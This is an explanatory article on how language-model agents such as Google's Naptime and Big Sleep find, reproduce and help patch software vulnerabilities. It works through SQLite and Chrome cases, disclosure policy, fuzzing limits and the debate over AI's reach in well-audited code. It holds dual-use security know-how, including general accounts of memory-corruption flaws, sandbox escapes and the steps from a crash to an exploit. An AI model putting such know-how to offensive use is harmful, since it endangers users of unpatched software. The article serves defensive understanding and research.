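# Generative AI in finding, exploiting and patching software vulnerabilities: the evidence and the dispute over its limits

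## What do finding, exploiting and patching a vulnerability involve?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone break its security, for instance by reading another person's files or taking control of the machine running it. Most flaws, such as a button that freezes the screen, are not vulnerabilities because nobody can use them to break security. An exploit is a working program or input that uses a vulnerability to do harm or gain access. Security researchers search for vulnerabilities so that developers can repair them before criminals or spies use them. For decades they have searched by reading code and running automatic tools.

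Since 2024, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have found previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. The first public examples came from experiments at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. Models have since also written exploits and patches (code changes that remove a flaw). The limits of this ability are disputed. Sceptics hold that the gains are limited to flaws that are easy to detect, and that subtle exploits will continue to take experts a long time. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "detect" means, and on what has to happen after someone first suspects a flaw before users are safe from it.

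### The life of a flaw

Suppose a volunteer writes a free program for printing recipe cards. The volunteer is its maintainer, a person responsible for an open-source project (one whose code anyone may read and reuse). The program sets aside memory for twenty ingredients, then copies in however many the recipe file lists without checking the number. Every recipe the volunteer tries has fewer than twenty, so nothing goes wrong and the volunteer has no reason to look at that code again. The missing check is a vulnerability, and it is a zero-day while the developers do not know about it. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of what language models can do in vulnerability research, cites earlier work in which zero-day attacks went on for 312 days on average before disclosure.

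Lbath and colleagues count a vulnerability as found only if the finder had no pointer to the suspect code and the maintainer, the vendor or an independent check confirms that the vulnerability is real. They treat validation as a separate task, in which someone confirms or rejects a suspected flaw from any source and backs a confirmation with a proof. This proof, which researchers often call a proof of concept, is an input or procedure that demonstrates the flaw, such as an overlong recipe for the recipe program.

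Triage means checking whether a reported flaw is real, new and serious. A careful finder does this before telling anyone, and the maintainer then does it again. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes the routine for the Chrome browser: discard spam and duplicates, reproduce the flaw on the affected versions, record its severity and when it entered the code, and pass it to whoever owns that part of the program. When people did this by hand, each report took from 5 minutes to 30 or more. Seriousness is often hard to judge. According to *security bugs*, the Linux kernel's instructions for reporting flaws, most reports to the kernel's security team describe ordinary bugs that the reporters have misjudged. The test is whether the bug gives an attacker an ability they should not have on a correctly configured system. The recipe flaw, for example, may be a vulnerability if people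 download recipes from strangers, but it is only a nuisance if they never open recipes other than those they typed themselves.

The usual measure of a vulnerability finder, human or machine, is the true-positive rate, the share of checked reports that prove to be real flaws. (Statisticians call this share precision and use "true-positive rate" for a different measure.) Lbath and colleagues grade systems by it because people can check every report a system delivers, but nobody knows how many flaws it missed in real software.

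Next the maintainer writes a patch. A patch that rejected only the recipe file in the report would defeat the proof of concept but leave the flaw in place, a mistake that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as patching the exploit. A sound patch compares the number of ingredients with the space available everywhere the program copies them, and still lets the program print valid recipes. A patch must therefore pass the project's tests and defeat the proof of concept, but doing both doesn't prove that it is sound. People wrote incomplete patches long before language models arrived. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the vulnerability fully.

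The maintainer then releases a new version, and the flaw usually receives a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. By the end of October 2026 that catalogue held 304,028 records published since 2018. The flaw is now an N-day, a vulnerability that has been disclosed or fixed but is still present on systems that nobody has updated. This phase can be more dangerous than the one before, because attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed. In Chrome, whose code is public, fixes have typically taken weeks to get from the shared code into the version most people run, and users must then restart the browser. Fixes for other products go through more steps. A chip maker may send a fix to a phone maker, which must then build it into its own software, and as Willis (2025), of Project Zero,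 points out, the fix doesn't help the phone's owner until the update is on the device.

### Why reports stay private, and for how long

Someone who finds a vulnerability has to decide whom to tell. Publishing it at once alerts attackers as well as users, but telling only the maintainer protects nobody if the maintainer does nothing. The standard compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and withholds the details for a set time, in most cases 90 days according to Lbath and colleagues, so that the maintainer can repair it first. A third party such as CERT/CC, an American coordination centre for vulnerability reports, can act as an intermediary between the two. CERT/CC describes the stages of the process as discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment, which is much the same path as the recipe flaw took.

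Keeping a flaw quiet for three months makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. That long seemed a safe assumption. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. In 2026 several organisations stopped relying on it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) describes two assumptions behind the old norms as out of date: that fixes move at human speed and that independent rediscovery is unlikely. The company, which develops Claude, reports a rising rate of rediscovery but gives no figure. It will keep flaws it reports from January 2027 private for 30 days if they are of high or critical severity and 45 days otherwise, with exceptions for software that is hard to update.

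Project Zero is moving in the same direction, but more slowly. Its old policy gave vendors 90 days to produce a fix and a further 30 for the fix to reach users. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team dropped the extra 30 days because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding details after the patch mostly creates a false sense of secrecy. The team now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a fix exists. This period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Vendors had warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that companies unable to meet a deadline might stop trying.

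The Linux kernel project goes further, instructing anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as already public, because several researchers tend to find the same bug at about the same time, often on the same day. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message to an open-source security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) identifies maintainers of other software, including the servers that translate internet names into addresses, who seem to have reached a similar view.

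### Two kinds of flaw, and how anyone knows they are real

The flaw in the recipe program is a memory-safety bug, which lets a program read or write memory it should not touch. The program writes the extra ingredients into memory that holds something else. Such bugs are common in C and C++, where programmers largely manage memory themselves. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), a paper on an automated bug-finding system, cites studies from Microsoft and Google that trace about 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to memory-safety bugs.

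In a logic bug, the program runs normally but permits something its rules forbid. For example, a town library's website might let members cancel their book reservations after checking that they have logged in and that the reservation exists. If it doesn't also check whose reservation it is, any member can cancel anyone else's.

A sanitizer, a tool built into a test version of a program, can confirm the recipe flaw automatically by stopping the program when it misuses memory. A standard one, LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, detects when a program reads or writes outside the space it has set aside, uses memory after releasing it, or releases the same memory twice. It roughly halves the program's speed, which is acceptable in testing. Given the overlong recipe, the test version halts when it writes the twenty-first ingredient. The tool does not need to be adapted to recipes, because the rule against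 writing outside one's own space applies to every program. It serves as an oracle, an automatic test of whether a suspected flaw is real. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Project Zero, included "perfect verification" in their principles for testing language models on this work, and a sanitizer crash comes close to it. But the crash shows only that the program misused memory. Whether an attacker could reach the flaw, and what they would gain, must still be determined in triage.

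On the library's website, the same tool would report nothing, because the program handles its memory correctly and a wrongful cancellation produces the same confirmation page as a rightful one. Whether a cancellation is rightful depends on how the person asking is related to the reservation's owner, under a rule the library set itself. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, sort flaws into three tiers along these lines. The bottom tier contains violations of rules that the programming language's machinery imposes, such as those on memory. The middle tier contains misuses of common components such as databases and file systems, where the patterns are at least familiar. The top tier contains breaches of one application's own policy, which they call business-logic vulnerabilities.

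To test AI systems on the top tier, they had to build a separate oracle for every flaw. They used the published advisory and patch to work out exactly what the program should have forbidden, placed hidden checks where the forbidden effect would appear, and confirmed that the checks triggered on the vulnerable version but not on the repaired one. The method works because someone had already found and fixed each flaw. A researcher looking for an unknown logic bug has no advisory or repaired version to work from. *LogicHunter* (2026) instead uses a language model to judge whether odd behaviour in a program is a genuine defect. This can be useful, but an oracle was supposed to replace such judgements, and the paper concedes that the model's verdicts can still vary from run to run.

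The two kinds are not perfectly distinct. Google (2017) reported that automatic testing had also found correctness bugs, including an arithmetic error in the encryption library OpenSSL. A test can compute the right answer to a calculation by another method, so an oracle was available. Automatic testing depends on someone being able to write a rule that a machine can check, and for memory safety that rule already exists.

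### From a flaw to an exploit

The order of difficulty reverses for exploitation. The library flaw takes no skill to exploit, because a malicious member uses the website in the ordinary way, but on someone else's reservation. The recipe flaw at first causes only a crash, and an attacker must do much more to take control of the machine.

CSET's explainer describes the work between finding a flaw and having a working exploit. The exploit writer may have to arrange the program's data in memory so that the stray write lands somewhere useful, and then keep the program running afterwards. Modern systems add protections against this, for example by shuffling where things sit in memory each time a program starts. These obstacles aren't visible in the flawed lines of code, so the exploit writer also has to watch the program run. Browsers confine the part that handles web pages in a sandbox, a restricted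 area from which it cannot reach the user's files, and an attacker who has taken over that part may need another flaw to get out. By contrast, CSET notes, exploits for simple flaws in web applications are often only a few lines long.

A flaw can be easy to confirm and hard to exploit, or the reverse. Anyone arguing about "hard" flaws therefore has to specify which kind of difficulty they mean.

### How people and machines search

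No method can find every vulnerability. CSET traces this to Rice's theorem, the result in computer science that no algorithm can decide every interesting question about the behaviour of every possible program. In practice, each method misses some flaws or raises false alarms, and usually does both.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Modern fuzzers record which parts of the code each input reaches and use that record to generate inputs that reach new parts. Each bug found this way comes with an input that reproduces it, which Glazunov and Brand think is a significant reason fuzzing has spread much more widely than static analysis. Fuzzing also suits bugs that depend on a combination of seemingly unrelated operations, which is why Google keeps fuzzing Chrome alongside using its AI tools.

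Fuzzing can miss vulnerabilities even when it runs for years. OSS-Fuzz, a free service started by Google, fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects. One of them, the media software GStreamer, had been in the service for seven years when a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* attributes this to the fuzzers reaching only about 19% of the code. Another program remained vulnerable because a component it relied on was never included in the testing. Even when a fuzzer reaches a faulty line, it can run that line nearly two thousand times without trying the one value that triggers the flaw, and the common measures of coverage ignore the order in which code runs. Fuzzers also limit the size of the input and allow each run only a few thousandths of a second, so they will probably miss a flaw that takes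 seconds to appear or needs gigabytes of input.

Static analysis examines code without running it, usually by matching it against patterns or tracing how data moves through it. It can cover code that no test reaches and flag a mistake before the program ships, but its warnings can be poor. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran versions of three well-known analysers on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ code, half of them vulnerable and half taken just after the fix. On a measure of whether the vulnerable snapshots drew more warnings, where chance would give 0.5, every tool scored between 0.495 and 0.526. The test is hard because a fix may change only a few lines and unrelated warnings will appear both before and after it, but a user would want a tool to tell those versions apart. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 static analysis tools,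 found that only 11.8% were claimed to have detected at least one exploitable vulnerability.

In manual review, an expert reads the code. This is the traditional way to find the library's missing check, because a person can consider what the site is supposed to allow. Glazunov and Brand describe a large part of security research as finding the right places to look and understanding what an attacker could control. GitHub's researcher still rates manual review highly for flaws that fuzzers cannot reach. It is limited by human time, because browsers and operating systems have millions of lines of code and change every day.

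A language model that reads a file once and lists possible flaws resembles a static analyser. It cannot check its own answers, and *Sifting the Noise* (2026) observes that it cannot navigate a large codebase either. An agent is a language model that can run tools, read the results and choose its next step. An agent examining the recipe program might read the code that loads a file, notice that nothing limits the copying, and suspect that a long list will overrun the space. It writes a file with a long list and runs the test version. If nothing happens, it might go back and find that an earlier step rejects files without a title. It then adds a title and tries again, and this time the sanitizer stops the program. An agent can also set up a fuzzer and study its output, so it combines the older methods more than it competes with them.

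The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, divides the work and checks its output. Chrome's harness has a second "critic" agent, with a separate context, that reviews the first agent's findings. The harness can also repeat a search over the same code, because a model does not give the same answer every time. On the library's website, an agent can still form a hypothesis and test it, but the test ends with a confirmation page, and somebody has to decide whether the library meant to allow what the agent did.

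### Four things that "the gains are limited" can mean

The sceptical claim may be that AI succeeds in neglected code, which nobody competent had searched, and will run out of flaws to find once it has searched that code. This reflects an older disagreement about whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Lbath and colleagues record some practitioners who expect the present surge of findings to pass and others who think that fixing bugs one by one will never exhaust them. Earlier studies found no clear sign that vulnerabilities were running out in mature software, but did find a decline in vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. A run of confirmed, serious flaws in code that experts and fuzzers had examined thoroughly for years would be evidence against the sceptical claim. Flaws in GStreamer would be weak evidence, because the fuzzers never reached four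 fifths of its code in its seven years in OSS-Fuzz. A bug's age is weaker evidence still.

The claim may instead be that AI finds little beyond what a sanitizer can confirm. That would be wrong if agents reported logic bugs in real software without a purpose-built oracle, and maintainers confirmed a share of those reports comparable to the share for memory-safety bugs. Counting AI findings by type will not settle the question, because memory-safety bugs could dominate the count for other reasons. If about 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code are memory-safety bugs, human experts working on that code would find a similar proportion. The people who run these systems also often choose targets where a crash can serve as proof.

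Another suspicion is that models are limited to what has already been published. In the strong form, a model recognises a particular program and reproduces a published flaw in it. Genuine zero-days count against this, and so would undiminished success on disguised programs, such as those from which Yang and colleagues removed names, version numbers and other identifying details. In the weak form, models find new flaws, but only of familiar types. Only a flaw that worked unlike anything published would refute this outright. Even if the weak form is true, it limits models little. CSET points out that most discovered vulnerabilities are variants of known patterns and that new classes are uncommon, so an AI restricted to variants could still do most of what human researchers do.

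On the last reading, all the claimed discoveries are real but the claimed exploits are not. CSET's explainer, written before the models of 2026, took roughly this position. It said that models could produce exploits for simple web flaws but became less precise and reliable as complexity grew. The evidence against this reading would be a working exploit for a current, well-defended program, with the usual protections switched on, that an agent built without an expert supplying the difficult steps. A crash, or success against a test version with the protections off, would not be enough. Since the sceptics also say that such work will take experts a long time, the hours and the number of failed attempts matter as much as the eventual success. An exploit that an agent built from a published patch would still count, even though the agent did not have to search for the flaw, because this reading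 concerns only what happens after someone has found it.

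## What did Google Project Zero's experiments with language models show?

Project Zero's researchers began building a system for language models in mid-2023 and published their first results in June 2024. Expectations at the time were low. That April, Meta had released *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), which included tests where models had to exploit flaws in computer-generated programs of about 100 lines. Most models failed to solve the tests completely, and Meta's researchers concluded that models could not yet write exploits on their own.

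Glazunov and Brand thought the tests were partly to blame. In each one, the model received a whole program and had to reply with a single string, the input that would break it. The model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right. Human researchers do all of these things, and Glazunov and Brand warned that a real advance could go unnoticed in tests that don't allow them.

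### Naptime

Their alternative was Naptime, which gave a model four tools. A code browser showed the source of any function and the places that used it. A Python interpreter let the model do calculations and build inputs that had to be correct to the byte. A debugger ran the program with AddressSanitizer switched on and let the model inspect values at chosen points. A reporting tool let the model give up or announce success, and a separate controller then checked whether the program had crashed.

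Glazunov and Brand set out four principles for testing models fairly, in addition to the perfect verification that this controller provided. Models should have room to reason at length, a program they can interact with, specialised tools, and many independent attempts. The researchers had hoped that a model would weigh several hypotheses within one run, but this proved very inefficient, so they had it start afresh for each attempt. Automatic checking makes repeated attempts practical because nobody has to read the failed ones.

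Glazunov and Brand reported that the top score on Meta's buffer overflow tests, in which the model must overrun a space in memory to make the program print an otherwise impossible result, rose from 0.05 to 1.00. On the "advanced memory corruption" tests, which require a crash, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo achieved both new scores. The 0.24, however, was the best that any model had managed in Meta's paper, and GPT-4 Turbo itself had scored 0.16. The new scores also count a test as solved if any one of up to 20 attempts succeeded. Google's own reruns make it possible to separate the effect of the tools from the effect of trying again:

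| GPT-4 Turbo's score (1.00 is full marks) | No tools, one attempt | No tools, best of 20 | Naptime, one attempt | Naptime, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Advanced memory corruption, easy shortcut removed | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

(The no-tools scores for memory corruption come from reruns in which a sanitizer detected the crashes, as it did in Naptime. This alone raised the model's score from 0.16 to 0.32.)

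On the buffer overflow tests, most of the gain came from letting the model reason and use tools, since a single attempt with Naptime far outscored 20 attempts without it. The successes without tools were all partial, and a model could get those by guessing an input of roughly the right length. A full score also required the exact contents, which a model doesn't have to guess if it can run Python and see what its input did to the program.

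On the memory corruption tests, by contrast, tools hardly helped on a single attempt. With more attempts, the score kept rising for models that had tools but soon levelled off for those without. Part of the improvement came from a flaw in the tests. Some of the generated programs contained a check that crashed on almost any unusual character, which gave models a much easier solution than Meta had intended. When Google removed the check, GPT-4 Turbo's best score fell from 0.76 to 0.55, still well above the 0.32 it reached without tools.

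Small changes to the test setup also raised the models' scores. Google's smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 0.26 on the buffer overflow tests with Naptime and 20 attempts. After the researchers added one sentence telling it to find a vulnerability and exploit it, its score rose to 0.72. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.60 on the original memory corruption tests with 16 steps per attempt and 0.76 with 32.

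Glazunov and Brand called the models' vulnerability research "admittedly rather basic" and thought that substantial progress was still needed before such tools would affect a researcher's daily work. Every puzzle contains a flaw, and the model always reaches it through input to one short program. The person who set the puzzle has therefore already chosen where to look, which is a large part of real research. The two researchers compared solving the puzzles to running a fuzzer on one component during a manual review, a useful job that an expert sets up.

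### The SQLite flaw of October 2024

Naptime then grew into Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Its first sizeable test on real software used SQLite, a free database engine that developers build into many other programs. The team chose SQLite because a competitor in a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, had used an AI system to find a less serious flaw in it.

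The team chose variant analysis rather than asking the agent to search all of SQLite for any flaw. Variant analysis starts from a known flaw or a recent change and looks for similar problems elsewhere in the code. Google Project Zero gave two reasons for the choice. The first was that attackers kept exploiting variants of flaws that developers had already patched, so fuzzing was evidently missing them. The second was that a model does better with a definite theory to test, namely that a known bug probably has a similar one nearby.

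The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, they gave the agent, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro, the developers' description and the altered lines, and asked it to look for related problems that might remain in the current code. In one run, the agent found a memory-safety bug that the team judged likely to be exploitable.

SQLite numbers the columns of a table, and in one place it also uses -1 to mark something that is not an ordinary column. One function that read this number failed to allow for -1. It used the number to calculate a position in an array, a row of numbered slots in memory, and wrote a value there. With -1, the position fell before the first slot, so the function overwrote whatever lay in front of the array, much as the recipe program in the previous section wrote past the end of its space. In the team's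 tests, this damaged part of a memory address that the program was about to use. An attacker who controls such an address can often do more than crash the program.

SQLite's developers had written a check that the position is within range, but they include it only in test versions, where the program halts if the check fails. Google gave the agent a test version, so the crash that confirmed the flaw came from the developers' own check. The agent still had to find a way to make the check fail.

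The agent found the flaw by a fairly indirect route. From the starting change, it formed a vague idea that SQLite might mishandle certain conditions in a query. It adapted a test that the developers had supplied with the change, but the test failed because it needed an extension missing from this copy of SQLite. The agent then searched the code for a built-in feature that could play the same role and tried again. The crash that followed was in a different function from the one it suspected, and the flaw was only loosely related to the starting change. The team remarks that this is common in human variant analysis too. The agent explained the cause precisely only after the crash, in a summary that the researchers considered almost ready to send to the developers.

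The researchers reported the flaw on 9 October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, according to SC Media. It had not yet appeared in an official release, so ordinary users were never exposed. Nobody had published the flaw before, which counts against the suspicion that models only ever repeat known findings. But Gemini benefited from what it had learned about SQLite in training. It often used the right built-in feature at once, and the researchers said they would have struggled to work out how to trigger the flaw even with the explanation in front of them. A model would have less of this knowledge about a company's private code.

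People did a considerable part of the work. They chose the program, selected the changes, decided that the agent should look for variants, built the tools, supplied a copy of SQLite with its internal checks turned on, and judged how serious the result was. The agent read the code, formed and revised a hypothesis, built an input that caused the crash, and explained it. Nobody wrote an exploit, so the experiment provides no evidence about whether models could write one.

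### Why fuzzers had missed it

SQLite was already among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs, and the input that triggers the flaw is short. Fuzzing had missed the flaw mainly because of how the fuzzers were set up and used. OSS-Fuzz tested a version of SQLite that did not include the affected feature. A second fuzzing set-up contained an older version of the faulty function, from before the flaw existed. A third could have reached the flaw, but few people seemed to use that set-up.

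The flaw was recent, and the fuzzers in regular use were not running the code that contained it. The find is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because the flaw had not survived years of competent searching.

The team therefore tested whether fuzzing would have found the flaw if someone had pointed it at the right code. They ran AFL, a well-known general-purpose fuzzer, on the same program the agent had examined, and made sure its starting examples contained the necessary keywords. AFL had not found the flaw after 150 CPU-hours. They then made the task easier, for instance by adding the keywords to the list from which AFL builds its inputs, but it still seemed to find the flaw quickly only when one of its examples was already very close to the input that caused the crash. An input triggered the flaw only if it reached the faulty lines with the special value.

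The experiment shows that the flaw was not easy for a standard fuzzer to find with a modest amount of computing time, but it does not show that fuzzing could not find it. The fuzzer ran for 150 CPU-hours, which is about six days on one processor core or an hour and a half on a hundred. That is little compared with services that fuzz continuously for years. AFL is also poorly suited to testing a database, as the team acknowledged, because most of the text it generates is not a valid query and SQLite rejects it immediately. The comparison is also incomplete, because the team did not report how much computing time the agent used or how many of its runs found nothing.

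The Big Sleep team wrote that a "target-specific fuzzer", one that an engineer has built for a particular program, would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities. That is a fair comparison of results, but the two methods need different kinds of human work. An engineer building such a fuzzer for SQLite has to understand its query language and decide which features to cover. Much of this must be done again for the next program, whereas Big Sleep's tools would mostly carry over.

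Google was also trying to combine language models with fuzzing. Its *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (November 2024) describes 26 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, including one in OpenSSL. Language models wrote or improved the fuzz targets, the small programs that feed a fuzzer's inputs to a chosen part of the software, and an ordinary fuzzer did the searching. Better fuzz targets address the weakness that had kept fuzzers from finding the SQLite flaw. By comparison, OSS-Fuzz had by then helped maintainers fix more than 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years.

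### How outside experts took the result

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that buys vulnerability reports, called Big Sleep's work "impressive" in IT Brew's *Google's Big Sleep AI agent finds a zero day* (2024). He also called the underflow (a write before the start of a block of memory) "a relatively simple bug" to find. His biggest reservation was that the agent had all of SQLite's source code, which outsiders don't have for products such as Windows or Adobe Reader. He concluded that models would be most useful to developers before release. The need for source code limits outsiders more than the software's owners, who always have it.

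Lee Neely, an editor at the security training organisation SANS, likewise saw a way to supplement a developer's existing tests. In SANS's *Google 'Big Sleep' LLM Tool Finds Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2024), he cautioned that the method used information about fixed flaws to find new ones. The programmer and writer Simon Willison treated this as the main insight, writing in *1st November 2024* (2024) that language models are well suited to checking for variants of flaws that people have already reported. Both are right that the agent had a lead to follow, but neither description quite fits the successful run, which started from a recent change that had little to do with the flaw. Writing about the field more broadly that week, Schneier (2024) said in *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities* that AIs weren't yet very good at finding vulnerabilities but were improving.

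Google believed that this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety bug in widely used software. But Ortega (2024), in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)*, had told a security mailing list in August that he had found a memory-safety bug in the core of the OpenBSD operating system almost six months earlier, using the language model Mistral-Medium and what he called a "simple tool". He was first unless his tool doesn't count as an "agent". His result also suggests that a language model can find a real flaw without Google's elaborate set-up, although we can't tell from one success how many false leads he had to discard.

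Brand told IT Brew that many research questions remained open about finding a very small vulnerability in a very large body of code. The team wanted to move on to browsers and operating systems.

### A flaw that attackers already had

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found a second flaw in SQLite. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, wrote that only attackers had known about the critical flaw, CVE-2025-6965, and that they were about to use it. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

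The agent had help from Google's threat analysts, who track hacking groups. A Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the analysts had found traces of a group preparing to use a zero-day but could not immediately identify the flaw. They passed their limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. Google would not say who the attackers were or what the clues contained.

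It is therefore hard to judge how much the agent contributed. Joyce (2025), who headed Google's threat intelligence group, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person in Big Sleep's place would have had to pore over two versions of the source code to find the flaw. This suggests that the analysts had already narrowed the search to SQLite, and perhaps to the changes between two of its versions. If so, the task resembled the variant analysis of 2024 more than an open-ended hunt. Lbath and colleagues require that a finder have no pointer to the suspect code, so by their standard it might not count as an independent discovery. It could still have been extremely useful, because the analysts needed an answer before the attackers struck.

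The flaw's severity is also in dispute. A query could contain more terms of a certain kind than SQLite had made room for, which could corrupt memory. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965*, an assessment by the company behind a widely used version of Linux, rates it "Important rather than Critical", with a score of 7.7 out of 10. An attacker would need to send complex queries to the database, and most programs that contain SQLite tightly control what reaches it. Red Hat also knew of no evidence that anyone could use the flaw to run their own code. If the attackers had a working exploit, that assessment was too mild. Google has not released evidence that would settle this, so the claim that Big Sleep stopped an attack rests on Google's word.

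### Twenty flaws in open-source software

Three weeks later, on 4 August, Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, announced that Big Sleep had reported its first 20 vulnerabilities. Çelebi (2025) reproduces the announcement in *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*. The affected software included the audio and video processor FFmpeg, the image editor ImageMagick and the database Redis. Google withheld the details because the developers had not yet fixed the flaws. Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities* therefore could not describe their severity in general, but it noted that the Redis flaw was rated "medium".

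A Google spokesperson, quoted by Slashdot from TechCrunch, said that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human intervention, and that a human expert had checked each report before Google sent it. People still chose the targets and maintained the system, but unlike with the first SQLite find, they did not need to take part between the start of a search and a reproduced crash.

An expert approved all 20 reports, but the system's true-positive rate can't be calculated without knowing how many others the expert rejected. Maintainers were by then complaining about worthless AI-written reports from other sources. Vlad Ionescu of RunSybil, a start-up that builds a competing system, said in Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities* that these reports look like gold but are "actually just crap". Google paid an expert to check its reports first,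 which spared volunteer maintainers the work of weeding out bad ones.

### Chrome

Chrome is a much larger and harder target than SQLite. Google's browser team had used language models since 2023, at first to improve its fuzzing. In 2025, Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's graphics software and in the engine that runs the code in web pages. In early 2026, the browser team built a new harness around Gemini to search the browser more widely. Google reports that the harness worked more efficiently and raised fewer false alarms, but gives no figures for either.

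One of the harness's finds, a sandbox escape that had been in Chrome's code for more than 13 years, convinced many on the team. An attacker who had already taken over the confined part of Chrome that handles web pages could use it to trick the rest of the browser into reading files on the user's computer. SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* identifies it as CVE-2026-3545. *CVE-2026-3545* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reproduces the catalogue record, which dates from 4 March 2026 and gives a severity score of 9.6 out of 10. Chrome rated it "High". The flaw is less dangerous alone than the score may suggest, because an attacker must first exploit another one.

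The record classes the flaw as insufficient checking of data in the part of Chrome that moves between pages. This is a different kind of mistake from the two SQLite flaws. Chrome did not write outside its memory, so a sanitizer would have had nothing to report. The new harness also works differently from Naptime. Its agents read source code on locked-down machines without running it, so they have no crash to confirm a finding. A proof of concept becomes important later, when Chrome's triage system tries to reproduce the report. The harness thus moved away from the perfect verification that Glazunov and Brand had wanted in 2024, and human knowledge of what Chrome is supposed to allow had to partly replace it.

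Google's engineers supplied that knowledge in several forms, most of them after the discovery of the 13-year-old flaw had shown that the approach could work. They built a knowledge base from Chrome's past vulnerabilities and its full code history. They also encouraged developers to add files explaining which parts of the program should trust which others, and the harness's critic agent reads these files when it reviews a suspected flaw. The team also let the harness use several models, some proprietary and some that anyone can download. In *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, Bawa (2026) mentions a similar guidance file that the team published for outside researchers to give to their own agents. Google does not describe the run that found the old flaw, so outsiders cannot tell how closely engineers directed it.

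Chrome versions 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google does not divide that total by who or what found each bug, so it is unclear how much the harness contributed to the increase. Outside researchers were also sending in far more reports. By March, Chrome had received more reports in 2026 than in all of 2025, and Bawa attributed the growing number of security bugs to AI models in general.

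A separate system checks new code before it reaches users. Every 24 hours, Big Sleep and CodeMender, a DeepMind agent for improving code security (Popa and Flynn, 2025, *Introducing CodeMender*), examine the changes that Chrome's developers submit. In May 2026 alone, the system blocked more than 20 vulnerabilities, including one that Google calls critical. Like the first SQLite experiment, it starts from recent changes, but it runs routinely, aims to repair flaws before release, and no longer needs a researcher to pick out promising changes by hand. Because these flaws never reached a released version, they left no public record that outsiders could examine, and the figure comes only from Google.

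## Does AI find flaws in code that experts have already searched for years?

A new method of finding bugs tends to work best at first. When a fuzzer first runs on a program, it finds the flaws it is good at finding, developers fix them, and each further crash takes longer to find. Sceptics expect language models to follow the same pattern once they have covered the code that nobody competent had searched before. If that is right, models should already be finding little in programs that experts and fuzzers have examined for years. Since 2025, researchers have used AI systems to search several such programs, including the operating system OpenBSD, the Firefox browser, the encryption library OpenSSL and curl, a data-transfer tool installed on billions of devices.

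### Two versions of the argument

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, an April 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier presumes that AIs will "clean up the obvious stuff first", leaving subtle flaws that take more computing to find. That would help defenders, who could then release software without any easily findable vulnerabilities. He lists among the unknowns whether AI can find the subtle flaws and how plentiful vulnerabilities are.

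The other version comes from AISLE, a security company that the model developer Cohere acquired in November 2026. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek agrees that shallow flaws in code without serious scrutiny are now cheap to find and have lost most of their value. But he argues that the flaws that matter most are still expensive to find and won't run out, because each better tool makes some hard flaws easy to find and exposes harder ones. He says this is why fuzzing, a form of automatic testing, still finds flaws in OpenSSL after a decade of continuous use.

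Vlcek's main evidence is what brokers pay for working exploits. The top bounty was $1.5 million in 2016 and $2.5 million in 2019. He says it is now between $7 million and $9 million, for an exploit that takes over a modern smartphone without any action by its owner. He reasons that these prices would have fallen if AI had made discovery cheap. But a buyer at that level gets several flaws, the work of combining them, and the assurance that nobody else has them. The price would also rise if phone makers improved their defences or more buyers bid. AISLE sells AI code audits, and the essay ends by offering one, so the company has a commercial reason to argue that a public model is not enough.

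If the simple argument is right, repeated searches of a well-examined program will find fewer and fewer flaws. Vlcek's argument implies that any one tool will eventually stop finding flaws, but that better or different tools will keep finding them.

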